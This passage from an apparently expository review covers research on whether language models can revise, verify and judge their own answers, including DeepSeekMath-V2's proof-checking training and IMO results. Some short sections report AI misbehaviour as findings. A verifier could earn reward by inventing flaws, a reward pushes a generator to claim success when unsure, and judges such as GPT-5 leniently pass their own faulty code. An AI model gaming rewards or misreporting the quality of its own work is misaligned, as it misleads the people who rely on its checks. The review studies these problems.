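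With another Alibaba model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, revising every answer on Corr2Cause raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the gated system stayed at 56.1%. This gate would have looked harmless if compared only with the first answers. Zhang therefore compares each gate with two simpler policies, keeping every first answer and revising every answer.

However, the gain that the gate missed may not have been much of an improvement in reasoning. Three other models each scored exactly 84.77% on Corr2Cause with their first answers, which suggests that each gave the same answer to every question. Qwen3-Coder-30B could have reached 83.7% largely by giving that answer more often. The instruction to correct any answer that the premises didn't justify may have encouraged this.

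Zhang also warns that, for some gates, the records don't show that the test questions were separate from those used to build the gate. The results are therefore better evidence that gating can help or hurt than of how much it helps. A gate might do better with information from inside the model. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that a confidence signal in a model's internal activity predicted which errors the model could correct, while none of the signals visible in its behaviour did.

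### Tasks where a second look helps

The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no earlier work in which prompting alone had produced successful self-correction, except on tasks unusually well suited to it, such as those whose answers break into parts that can be checked separately. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested that idea on newer models.

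Their most favourable task was Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. The model gets a formula such as "(A or not B) and (B or C)" and must make each letter true or false so that the whole formula is true. Finding a solution to a long formula can be very hard, but checking one only takes substitution. If the model proposes that A is false and that B and C are true, it can find the error by substituting those values into the first bracket, which comes out false.

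Revision raised accuracy on SAT for every model. Mistral Large went from 34.6% to 65.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. Revision spoiled a correct answer on at most 2.1% of all problems for any model. These gains resemble those of Yu and colleagues' networks on Sudoku, where, as in SAT, a wrong answer breaks a visible rule.

The results were very different on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Stav and colleagues used its multiple-choice questions, and every model's score rose a little after revision. But they report each outcome as a share of all questions, which makes the harm look small when a model starts with few right answers. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 11.0% to 13.5%. Revision changed right answers to wrong ones on 8.5% of all questions, so the model lost about 77% of its right answers while correcting only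 12% of its wrong ones. It seems to have been replacing one guess with another more than finding mistakes.

Stav and colleagues also asked two other language models to rate how checkable the answers were in each subtask of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning problems. Average gains from revision rose with checkability (rank correlation 0.65) and with the amount of reasoning a subtask required (correlation 0.54). Subtasks that scored low on both, such as recommending a film, gained nothing or lost accuracy.

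In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, so it was barely distinguishing good clues from bad ones, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved at the game, so Stav and colleagues treat this result as a quirk of one model on one task.

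### Gains that come from readable answers

Some apparent corrections have nothing to do with reasoning. The program that scores a benchmark has to find the final answer in the model's text. If the model runs out of tokens before stating its answer, or doesn't use the expected format, the program marks it wrong. A second response may then state the same answer in a form the program can read, which raises the accuracy score even though the answer hasn't changed.

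Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured how often this happens. They split each change in accuracy into a content part, from questions where the program could read both answers, and a format part, from questions where it could read only one. With Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, revision raised accuracy by 14.5 points, of which the content part was 0.7 points.

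The same problem can make revision look harmful. With prompts that often led responses to hit the token limit, the smaller Qwen3.5-4B lost 6.8 points on GSM8K after revision. With repaired prompts, it gained 1.0 point. Almost all of both changes came from the format part. Kim found in *SIEVE* that a simple self-check improved none of six small models on GSM8K and lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score by 15.5 points. That result is hard to interpret because differences in the prompt and token limit might account for much of the loss.

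A readable second answer could still contain a real correction. To test this, Chen and colleagues forced a readable final answer at the end of the models' existing reasoning, both before and after revision. Where many first answers had been unreadable, this closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and its content part. Two models still gained about five points on MMLU. Those points might reflect real corrections, or forcing an answer might itself have helped the models.

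A cruder test added "Therefore, my final answer is" to Qwen3.5-4B's unreadable first responses on GSM8K and let the model continue briefly. It gave the right answer in 63.5% of cases. The full revision procedure used much more compute and gave the right answer in only 19.2% of the same cases.

Two much larger models followed the same pattern. Revision raised the scores of Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B by 8 to 27.5 points, but changes in the content of their answers had no net effect on the score in any of the five tests. The evidence for these models is weaker because the program couldn't read between 22% and 49% of their first answers. Questions with two readable answers may also have been easier, which would leave less to correct. Format doesn't explain all the changes in accuracy. On TriviaQA, which asks for short factual answers, Qwen3.5-4B gained three points by changing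 the content of its answers. The smallest models often changed readable answers, and in five of six tests this made them less accurate.

This casts doubt on some of the largest changes in Zhang's results, because Zhang also counts unreadable answers as wrong. Devstral-2, a model with 123 billion weights, fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ after revision. Since guessing would get about half of yes-or-no questions right, many of its revised answers were probably unreadable. The first scores on GSM8K also look suspiciously low. Qwen2.5-72B scored only 40.9%, whereas GPT-3.5 had scored 75.9% in 2023. In one run that Zhang examined closely, the model had just 256 tokens for its first response. If such a limit cuts off the working, the scoring program may take an intermediate number as the final answer. Some of Llama-3.1-8B's gain of 25.5 points could therefore come from a second chance to finish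 the calculation, although Zhang doesn't give the token limit for that run.

### Whether stronger models' errors are harder to correct

The formula explains why an accurate model has less to gain from revision even if its recovery rate stays the same. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, proposes that the recovery rate also falls as models become more accurate. On this "error depth" hypothesis, strong models no longer make the arithmetic slips that a second look would catch. Their remaining errors are mostly misread questions and faulty plans, and a model that misread a question once is likely to misread it again.

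Li gave three models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and asked them to correct the ones they got wrong. DeepSeek-Chat, which was 94% accurate, corrected 5 of its 30 errors, or 16.7%. GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its 168 errors, and Claude 3 Haiku corrected 29.1% of its 148. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes but 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's.

This evidence is weak. With only 30 errors, DeepSeek-Chat's true recovery rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes both of the other rates. The models also classified their own errors, so a model that misunderstood a problem had to recognise its misunderstanding to classify the error correctly. Some of a very accurate model's remaining "errors" may be mistakes in the benchmark's answer key, which checking would not fix.

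The larger studies don't show recovery rates falling steadily as accuracy rises, either. In Zhang's results on GSM8K, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion weights initially got 79.5% of answers right and recovered 48.1% of its errors, while Llama-3.1-8B initially got 17.4% right and recovered 35.0%. In Stav and colleagues' results on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, Gemini 3 Pro was by far the most accurate of five models on the open-ended questions and had the lowest recovery rate, about 9%. It was also the most accurate on the multiple-choice questions, but there it had the second-highest recovery rate, about 25%.

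*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of repeated program repair by GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, suggests a better version of the hypothesis, that an error's depth depends on the model and the task together. A failed program was 36 times as likely to recover if at least one of the model's other first attempts at the same task had passed. Among the programs that never recovered, between about 38% and 49% came out the same for ten attempts in a row. The models received feedback on their programs, so this wasn't purely intrinsic correction. Revision mostly works where the model could already solve the problem on another try, so simply trying again might have worked too.

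### Results on frontier models

In recent tests, revising their answers made some leading models slightly more accurate and others slightly less. In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng tested repeated revision on two sets of mathematics problems and a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and OpenAI's o4-mini did not change. GPT-5 and the other models they tested lost accuracy. Only models that changed fewer than 0.5% of their correct answers to wrong ones avoided a loss. A model that starts at 95% accuracy and spoils 0.5% of its correct answers must fix 9.5% of its wrong ones to break even.

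In Stav and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Pro's score on the open-ended questions of BIG-Bench Extra Hard rose from 80.9% to 82.3%. Stav and colleagues suggest that a strong model may already correct itself while it reasons, leaving less for a separate revision to fix. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, likewise found that further self-correction did little for reasoning models and took a lot of time. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may have lower harm rates.

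More structured checking can work better than simply asking a model to reconsider. Tie and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write questions to test its answer, respond to them, and then revise. On three difficult benchmarks, it corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and changed 7.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, revision would improve any model whose initial accuracy is below about 84%.

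The harm rate seems easier to change than the recovery rate. Liu and Meng told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to verify its answer before revising it. Its harm rate fell from 2% to 0%, and a loss of 6.2 points over repeated rounds became a gain of 0.2 points. The prompt stopped the model from changing right answers to wrong ones but hardly helped it correct wrong answers. Liu and Meng think that improving correction probably takes training.

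## A model judging its own answers and other models' answers

A model can also check an answer without rewriting it. A verifier reads a question and a proposed answer and judges the answer correct or incorrect. The system keeps the answers the verifier accepts, and either discards the others or tries those questions again. The verifier can be the model that wrote the answer or a different one, so researchers can test whether it matters which model does the checking.

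Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 openly available models on nine benchmarks, including Sudoku, competition mathematics, matrix multiplication and tests of factual knowledge. They describe each verifier by two rates, the share of right answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it accepts. Combined with the solver's accuracy, these give the verifier's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct:

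precision = (accuracy × right answers accepted) / [accuracy × right answers accepted + (1 − accuracy) × wrong answers accepted].

Verifier gain is the verifier's precision minus the solver's accuracy without the verifier. Yu and colleagues used the same formula for the individual steps of their small networks.

Suppose a solver answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the verifier accepts 540 (90%) of those answers. The gain then depends on how many of the 400 wrong answers the verifier also accepts.

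| Share of wrong answers accepted | Right answers among those accepted | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 540 of 620 | 87% | 27 points |
| 50% | 540 of 740 | 73% | 13 points |
| 90% | 540 of 900 | 60% | 0 |

In the last row, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts carry no information. A verifier's accuracy can hide this problem. If a solver is right 95% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything gives the correct verdict 95% of the time, but its gain is zero.

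Verifier gain is exactly the improvement a user gets by reading only the accepted answers and leaving the other questions unanswered. If the system tries again after each rejection, the real improvement may be smaller. A solver that always fails on the same 400 questions would gain nothing from further attempts at them. Lu and colleagues tested 144 pairings of solver and verifier with up to ten attempts per question. The predicted gains tracked the actual ones, more closely with ten attempts than with three, so the measure is useful for comparing pairings.

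### Checking oneself, one's family and other families

Lu and colleagues' main comparison used 21 models that had received further training after pretraining. Each model judged its own solutions, solutions from other models in its family (such as other sizes of Qwen3), and solutions from other families. Judging solutions from other families gave the largest gains, and self-verification gave the smallest. In the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, which contained the strongest solvers, self-verification added almost nothing.

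Models that solved problems more accurately accepted more of their own wrong answers and more wrong answers from other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. Training the Qwen3 models beyond the first stage made them much better at solving problems and better at judging other families' answers, but it also made them accept more of their own wrong answers.

Lu and colleagues measured how similar the text of two models' solutions to the same problems was. Verifiers accepted more of a solver's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar. The gain also fell as similarity rose between models from different families, but gains within families were too small to show a clear trend.

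These comparisons probably exaggerate the benefit of using a different family. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones adds 27 points to the accuracy of a solver that is right 60% of the time, but less than 8 points if the solver is right 90% of the time. A strong model judging itself is always checking a strong solver, while its average across other families includes many weak solvers. Weak solvers' mistakes may also be easier to spot.

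A strong verifier might also solve the problem itself and compare its answer with the ones it is judging. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, describes a strong verifier that beat a majority vote but barely did better than when it answered the questions alone. In such a case, the simpler system is the stronger model answering without any checking.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of judging one's own errors from these differences in ability. Six fairly small models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged the wrong answers of all six without being told who wrote them. The researchers adjusted for how readily each model accepts answers in general and how convincing each model's errors are. All six models were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', with odds between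 2.3 and 8.5 times as high. A model that accepts 60% of comparable wrong answers from other models would therefore accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

When the models answered the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time, so they weren't accepting those answers only because they had been shown them. After five rounds of revision using the verdicts as feedback, between 67% and 96% of the answers that started wrong, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had the verifier's approval, and at most 5.9% had been corrected.

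A narrower check worked better, even with the same model. Jin and colleagues had the model produce a second answer independently, then identify a visible detail that would decide between the two. A fresh copy of the model looked for that detail without seeing either answer, and its finding determined the verdict. The check caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the verifier had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the right ones.

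### Whether reasoning models have already checked

Lu and colleagues suggest that the gains from self-verification may also be small because reasoning models have already checked their work while solving the problem. Stav and colleagues suggested the same explanation for revision. To test this, Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". These appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5, which benefited more from checking themselves.

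Counting phrases such as "wait" can't show how much checking a model did, since models can learn to write them by imitation. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead had GPT-5 classify each step in four reasoning models' solutions to mathematics problems. Steps in which a model commented on its own reasoning often made up a third or more of the total. In Qwen3-8B's solutions, 40–58% of those steps rechecked an earlier result, and about 85–95% of the rechecks confirmed it.

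Checks a model makes after a complete answer seem to achieve little. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models and found that more than 90% of the reflections after a first answer left it unchanged. These reflections took up 17% to 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

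Reflections that change nothing may still be real checks. In Long and colleagues' study, 5–15% of rechecks found an error. Those rechecks could also have fixed mistakes before the model reached its first answer, and such fixes wouldn't show up as a benefit of checking in Kang and colleagues' accuracy comparison.

Learning from examples of checking may help a model more than the checks themselves. Kang and colleagues trained two models on sets of solutions that stopped after stating the answer once, twice, and so on up to six times, with the same total number of tokens in each set. Training on the longest solutions gave accuracy about four points higher than training on the shortest, but almost all of that gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from later corrections. Yu and colleagues' smallest network also improved when it learned to check, though the checking itself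 didn't help.

Lu and colleagues' two explanations are compatible. A model that has already removed the errors it can recognise is left with those it can't, so it will probably accept them on a second check. A different model may still catch some of them if it doesn't have the same blind spots.

### Errors that two models share

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If the first accepts a share p₁ of false claims and the second a share p₂, then

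share that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)],

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each checker accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept only 1%, and if their errors are identical, both accept the full 10%. A correlation of 0.36 gives 4.2%, and a correlation of 0.26 gives 3.3%.

Gorbett and colleagues found those two average correlations for same-family and mixed-family pairs, respectively, among 15 open models. They estimated each model's judgments from its internal activity. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs, compared with 8.9% in mixed-family pairs. With another method of reading the internal activity, mixed-family pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. Choosing an accurate checker therefore seems to matter more than choosing one from another family. But the models judged a fixed list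 of claims, so the study doesn't measure a model's extra tendency to accept its own errors, which Jin and colleagues found.

Independent checkers may also become harder to find. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models that share a developer or architecture.

### Self-preference under detailed scoring rules

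Developers often use language models to grade other models' work because human graders are slow and expensive. A judge shows self-preference if it rates its own output more favourably than the output deserves. Detailed scoring rules might prevent this by leaving less to the judge's discretion.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with rules that a program could check, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a particular test. For requirements that an output had failed, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own output with how often it wrongly passed the output of unrelated models. On the coding tasks, most of the 12 judges were more lenient with their own work. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code 20 times as often as other models' code. Its verdicts were 97% accurate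 overall, so this ratio may compare two fairly low error rates. GPT-5's bugs might also have been subtler than other models' bugs, but when code was grouped by how hard it was to judge, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups.

The effect was much weaker for simple writing instructions, where only two judges showed a statistically clear preference for their own answers. On a medical benchmark with more subjective rules, GPT-5 favored its own answers by about 4 points out of 100, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored its own answers more harshly than those of other models. When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote among five judges on the writing instructions, self-preference fell but didn't disappear.

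Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found self-preference in all eight recent models they tested, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote them. The researchers measured bias by taking the average rank the other seven models gave an answer and subtracting the rank its own model gave it. For example, if the other models rank an answer fifth on average and its own model ranks it third, the bias is 2 places. The average bias was 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for a Qwen model to 2.94 for one version of GPT-5.6.

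Removing the scoring criteria hardly changed the bias, and revealing the authors' names reduced it slightly, so the bias didn't depend on telling judges which answer was theirs. A model may write and judge medical answers by the same standards. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) describes a different effect, in which models such as GPT-4o linked positive words to whichever model name the prompt said was theirs. Doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers in Ansari and colleagues' study, so its results show that judges disagree with one another about their own work, but not which judges are right.

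Some apparent self-preference is poor judgment. A model that got a question wrong may be unable to tell its own wrong answer from a better one. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior answer from another model. If the judge picks the substitute just as often, it isn't favouring itself. When they repeated four earlier sets of experiments with this control, the judges' uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On a reading test, for example, Llama-3.1-8B chose its own inferior answers 33.5% of the time but chose the substitutes more often.

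This control matters for deciding what to do about the bias, because hiding which model wrote an answer can't help a judge that lacks the knowledge to assess it. But a wrong answer accepted for lack of knowledge does as much harm to someone relying on the verdict as one accepted out of favouritism.

### Voting among repeated answers

Lu and colleagues compare verification with a solver's unchecked answers. Majority voting is a harder test, because the computation used for verification could instead generate more answers to vote on.

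Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two at equal cost. If each of *S* solutions gets *V* verifications, and a verification is λ times as long as a solution, the total cost in units of one solution is

cost = *S*(1 + λ*V*).

When each verification is twice as long as a solution, generating 8 solutions and checking each one 32 times takes as much compute as generating 520 solutions. Earlier studies compared the methods using the same number of solutions, which left out the compute used for verification.

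Voting was more accurate than verification when both used the same small or medium amount of computation. Singhi and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B solve competition problems and used a version of the same model, trained for verification, to check the solutions. Verification needed 8 times as much computation as voting to match its accuracy, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8 points. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that checked its own solutions without extra training, needed 4 times as much to match voting and 16 times as much to beat it by 2.5 points.

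Voting eventually stops improving because it can only find the solver's most common answer. If a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a large vote will almost always choose the wrong answer and so do worse than a single attempt. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that on one set of hard science questions, a vote among 64 answers raised a small Llama model's accuracy from about 25% to 30%, but left a small Qwen model very slightly worse than a single answer did. A good verifier can pick out a right answer that appears only once, and Singhi and colleagues found that verification helped most on the hardest problems when the budget was large. A verifier can add little when voting already gets nearly everything right that the solver can, and in *Selecting or Solving?*, no verifier beat the vote in such cases.

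A system can also use voting to decide which answers to trust, by declining to answer when the votes are split. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, compared this with a much more elaborate check on 100 difficult science questions. Their system rewrote each solution as a series of justified steps and had language models judge every step. It accepted answers in 35% of attempts, and 87.6% of those were correct. Taking eight votes used about as many output tokens and answered 35% of the questions, 82.9% of them correctly. With so few questions, the true difference could plausibly be between 8 points in favour of voting and 18 points in favour of verification.

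Training a model specifically to verify can reduce the computation that checking requires. Singhi and colleagues' trained verifier needed as little as a sixteenth of the computation that an untrained one used to reach the same accuracy. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), a trained verifier with 8 billion weights scored two answers at a time, and the system generated more only if the verifier rejected both. With the larger Qwen3-32B answering AIME problems, the system reached 77% accuracy with three-quarters of the tokens that voting used.

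## DeepSeekMath-V2: a model trained to check its own proofs

Voting works on answers short enough to compare, but not on proofs. Two correct proofs of the same theorem may share almost no lines, and a single bad step can invalidate a proof. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, look for flaws in them and repair any it found.

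DeepSeek-AI trained its earlier model R1 by rewarding correct final answers, which does not penalize bad reasoning. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method, and a program that compares only final answers would give full marks. This kind of reward is also useless when the task is to prove a given statement, because the question already contains the conclusion. Shao and colleagues report that models trained this way often write invalid proofs and often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws.

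Researchers who want models to improve by checking themselves hope for a generation–verification gap, meaning that a model can recognise a good solution more reliably than it can produce one. The gap is large for Boolean satisfiability, where a model can check a solution by substitution. Shao and colleagues found no such gap for prose proofs. When they asked a generator already trained to write better proofs to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even where a separate verifier easily found flaws. The same generator could improve a proof once it received the verifier's criticisms, so the failure was in what Nelson and Narens call monitoring, not control.

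### Training a verifier and checking its criticisms

Shao and colleagues started with the verifier. They collected 17,503 contest problems from the website Art of Problem Solving and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematical experts then scored a sample of these proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error got 0. The verifier learned to read a proof, summarise any flaws and give a score, and it earned

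reward = 1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|,

or nothing if it ignored the required format.

This reward has a loophole. If the experts gave a proof 0, the verifier could earn the full reward by also giving it 0, even if it justified the score with a made-up flaw. It would then be right for the wrong reason, a fault that final-answer rewards had also left in the solvers. To close the loophole, the experts also scored the quality of the verifier's criticisms, and Shao and colleagues used those scores to train a meta-verifier, which judges whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. They then continued training the verifier, with its reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating.

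After the verifier was trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier, the meta-verifier's average rating of the quality of its criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training. The scores the verifier gave to proofs stayed as accurate as before. Some of the rise may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier tends to rate highly, rather than from better criticisms.

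Checking a criticism is easier than finding one. If the verifier objects that step 4 divides by *n* − 2, which might be zero, the meta-verifier can check that step. If the verifier finds no flaws, the meta-verifier has to check the whole proof again to confirm this. Meta-verification therefore works well for catching false alarms but poorly for catching missed errors.

### A reward for judging one's own proof

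Next, Shao and colleagues trained a generator to write a proof followed by an analysis of that proof, with the same scoring rules as the verifier. The verifier scored the proof and rated the analysis. The generator's reward was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × agreement × quality of the self-analysis,

where agreement is 1 minus the difference between the generator's score for its own proof and the verifier's score. The table shows what the generator earns if its self-analysis is of the highest quality.

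| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward for the proof | Reward for the self-analysis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A failed proof receives a reward of up to 0.24 if the generator's self-analysis rates it as failed and describes real flaws, and nothing if the self-analysis rates it as correct. The generator does best by finding and fixing the flaws, which can raise the reward from 0.24 to 1.

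The 0.24 reward for admitting failure can affect training more than its size suggests. Shao and colleagues used the group-based training method that DeepSeek-AI used for R1, which compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. Suppose all sixteen attempts at a problem fail. If only the proof counted, every attempt would earn 0 and the model would learn nothing from the problem. When the self-analysis also counts, the model can still learn, but only from how it judges its failed proofs. If four attempts admit failure and earn 0.24 while twelve claim success and earn 0, those four get the same relative scores as four correct proofs among twelve failures would get under a simple right-or-wrong reward, because the method divides by the spread of the rewards.

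However, the reward doesn't train the generator to report how sure it is. Suppose the verifier has a 60% chance of scoring a proof 1 and a 40% chance of scoring it 0. If the quality of the self-analysis is the same either way, claiming success gives an expected agreement of 0.6, admitting failure gives 0.4, and the middle score gives 0.5. The generator does best by claiming success, as it would if the chance were 99%.

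The reward also depends on the verifier's score, which may be wrong. If a proof contains an error that neither the verifier nor the generator detects, the generator earns the full 1 for calling the proof sound. The two could plausibly miss the same errors, because the generator began each round of training as a copy of the verifier.

### Labelling harder proofs

As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler and the verifier began to miss them. The verifier needed new examples, but experts take longer to mark harder proofs. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the marking:

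1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, independently.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a flaw, the model performs several meta-verifications, and the criticism stands if most of them confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score. If no criticism survives, the proof gets 1. Otherwise the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

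In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human markers, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

The procedure recreates a generation–verification gap by using more computation for checking. If one analysis has a 30% chance of detecting a particular flaw, eight independent analyses have a 94% chance that at least one will detect it. The verifier can then train on the resulting label and learn to find such flaws in a single reading. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of flaw, the procedure would label the proof perfect even after sixty-four readings, and the verifier would train on its own mistake as if it were correct.

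People contributed a good deal to this model's ability to check itself. They wrote the scoring rules, marked the first proofs and criticisms, and helped with the labelling until the last two rounds. After training, the model could work on a new problem without outside judgment, but it judged its own proofs partly by the experts' standard. That may explain why it did better than the untrained models in Lu and colleagues' study, which were poor at catching their own errors.

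### What experts graded and what the model graded

For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues ran a large search in which the final generator did all the writing and checking. It wrote 64 proofs of a statement and analysed each one 64 times, making 4,096 analyses before any revision. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of the analyses of it, preferably ones in which it had reported flaws, and wrote a revised proof for each proof-analysis pair. It repeated this for up to sixteen rounds and stopped early if a proof passed all 64 checks.

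| Test | Result | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | Five of six problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Four of six solved, partial credit on a fifth | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, a US undergraduate contest | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google's Gemini Deep Think on the basic half, competitive with it on the advanced half | Experts |
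| 91 unpublished school-contest problems, single attempts | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five branches of mathematics | The model's own verifier |
| 31 problems proposed for IMO 2024, up to eight attempts in sequence | Scores rose with more rounds of revision | The model's own verifier |

The last two results are weaker evidence than the others. Training had rewarded the generator for proofs that this verifier scored highly, and GPT-5 and Gemini had no such training, so the verifier wasn't a neutral judge between them. On the Olympiad proposals, the verifier gave higher scores to the proofs that the generator rated highest than to its average proof. This shows that the generator's ratings agreed with the verifier's, but both could be wrong about the same proof.

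The expert-graded contests give better evidence that the model could tell its good proofs from its bad ones. Every problem that experts marked as fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and when the model didn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof. However, the three contests had only 24 problems, and all were public before Shao and colleagues published their results, so some of the solutions may have been in the model's training data. The experiments also don't include a generator trained without the reward for self-analysis, so they show that the whole system works, but not how much that reward contributed.

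### A checking loop for untrained models

Models can do well without this training. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used only prompts. The model writes a solution and then tries to improve it. Under a new prompt, the same model acts as a strict examiner, which must list problems as either critical errors or gaps in the justification, without fixing them. An optional step removes mistaken complaints from the list. The model then revises the solution, and the cycle repeats. The system accepts a solution only if it passes the examination five times, and abandons it if serious faults keep appearing.

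With this loop, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems. They had scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively in a separate evaluation by the MathArena project, in which each model wrote 32 solutions to every problem and chose its own best. MathArena later tested the loop on a new university contest, where it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 57.7% to 94.5%.

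These gains contrast with the losses that Huang, Chen and colleagues found in 2023 when they asked models to critique and revise their answers to school mathematics problems. The newer models were much stronger, and the loop has safeguards against false alarms that a simple request to reconsider lacks. Huang and Yang observed that the examiner seldom missed a critical error, but they didn't measure how often it did. They also attribute part of the improvement to extra thinking time. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per step and almost always ran out during its first attempt, so the second step let it finish. The comparison with 32 attempts doesn't remove this effect, because none of those attempts had a second allowance to continue the same argument.

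Google's Aletheia (2026), which runs on Gemini Deep Think, divides the work in a similar way. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe it in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* as a research agent in which a generator, a verifier and a reviser take turns, and credit it with extending this approach from contest problems to research mathematics.

### Nemotron at IMO 2026

Moshkov and colleagues built a system from Nvidia's openly available model Nemotron 3 Ultra and entered it in IMO 2026. They trained one copy of the model using most of DeepSeekMath-V2's reward, but set the weight on self-analysis to zero, so this stage of training rewarded only the proof. They trained another copy to imitate 414,890 examples written by a newer DeepSeek model, more than half of which were checks of proofs. The original and both trained copies wrote proofs, and the trained copies also checked them. The system accepted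 a proof only if it received full marks in all sixteen judgments, and gave up on a problem if no proof had passed after eight rounds of searching.

Official graders gave Moshkov and colleagues' system 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for a gold medal. The system didn't use DeepSeekMath-V2's reward for self-analysis, but its score doesn't show that the reward is useless, because Moshkov and colleagues also started from a different model, used several copies and used imitation to teach one of them to check proofs.

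The strict rule worked well in the contest. It accepted proofs of four problems, all of which earned full marks. The system was still searching for proofs of the other two when time ran out, and its best attempts earned one point each. Its average ratings were less reliable, implying a total of about 32 points because they gave too much credit to the two unsolved problems. Moshkov and colleagues later asked three models from other companies, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, to grade the proofs. These models also arrived at about 32 and overrated the proofs of the same two problems, which Moshkov and colleagues call "a shared blind spot".

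To see how strict the checking needed to be, the researchers examined 300 proofs, many chosen because they were hard to judge, and used the outside jury's verdicts as the standard.

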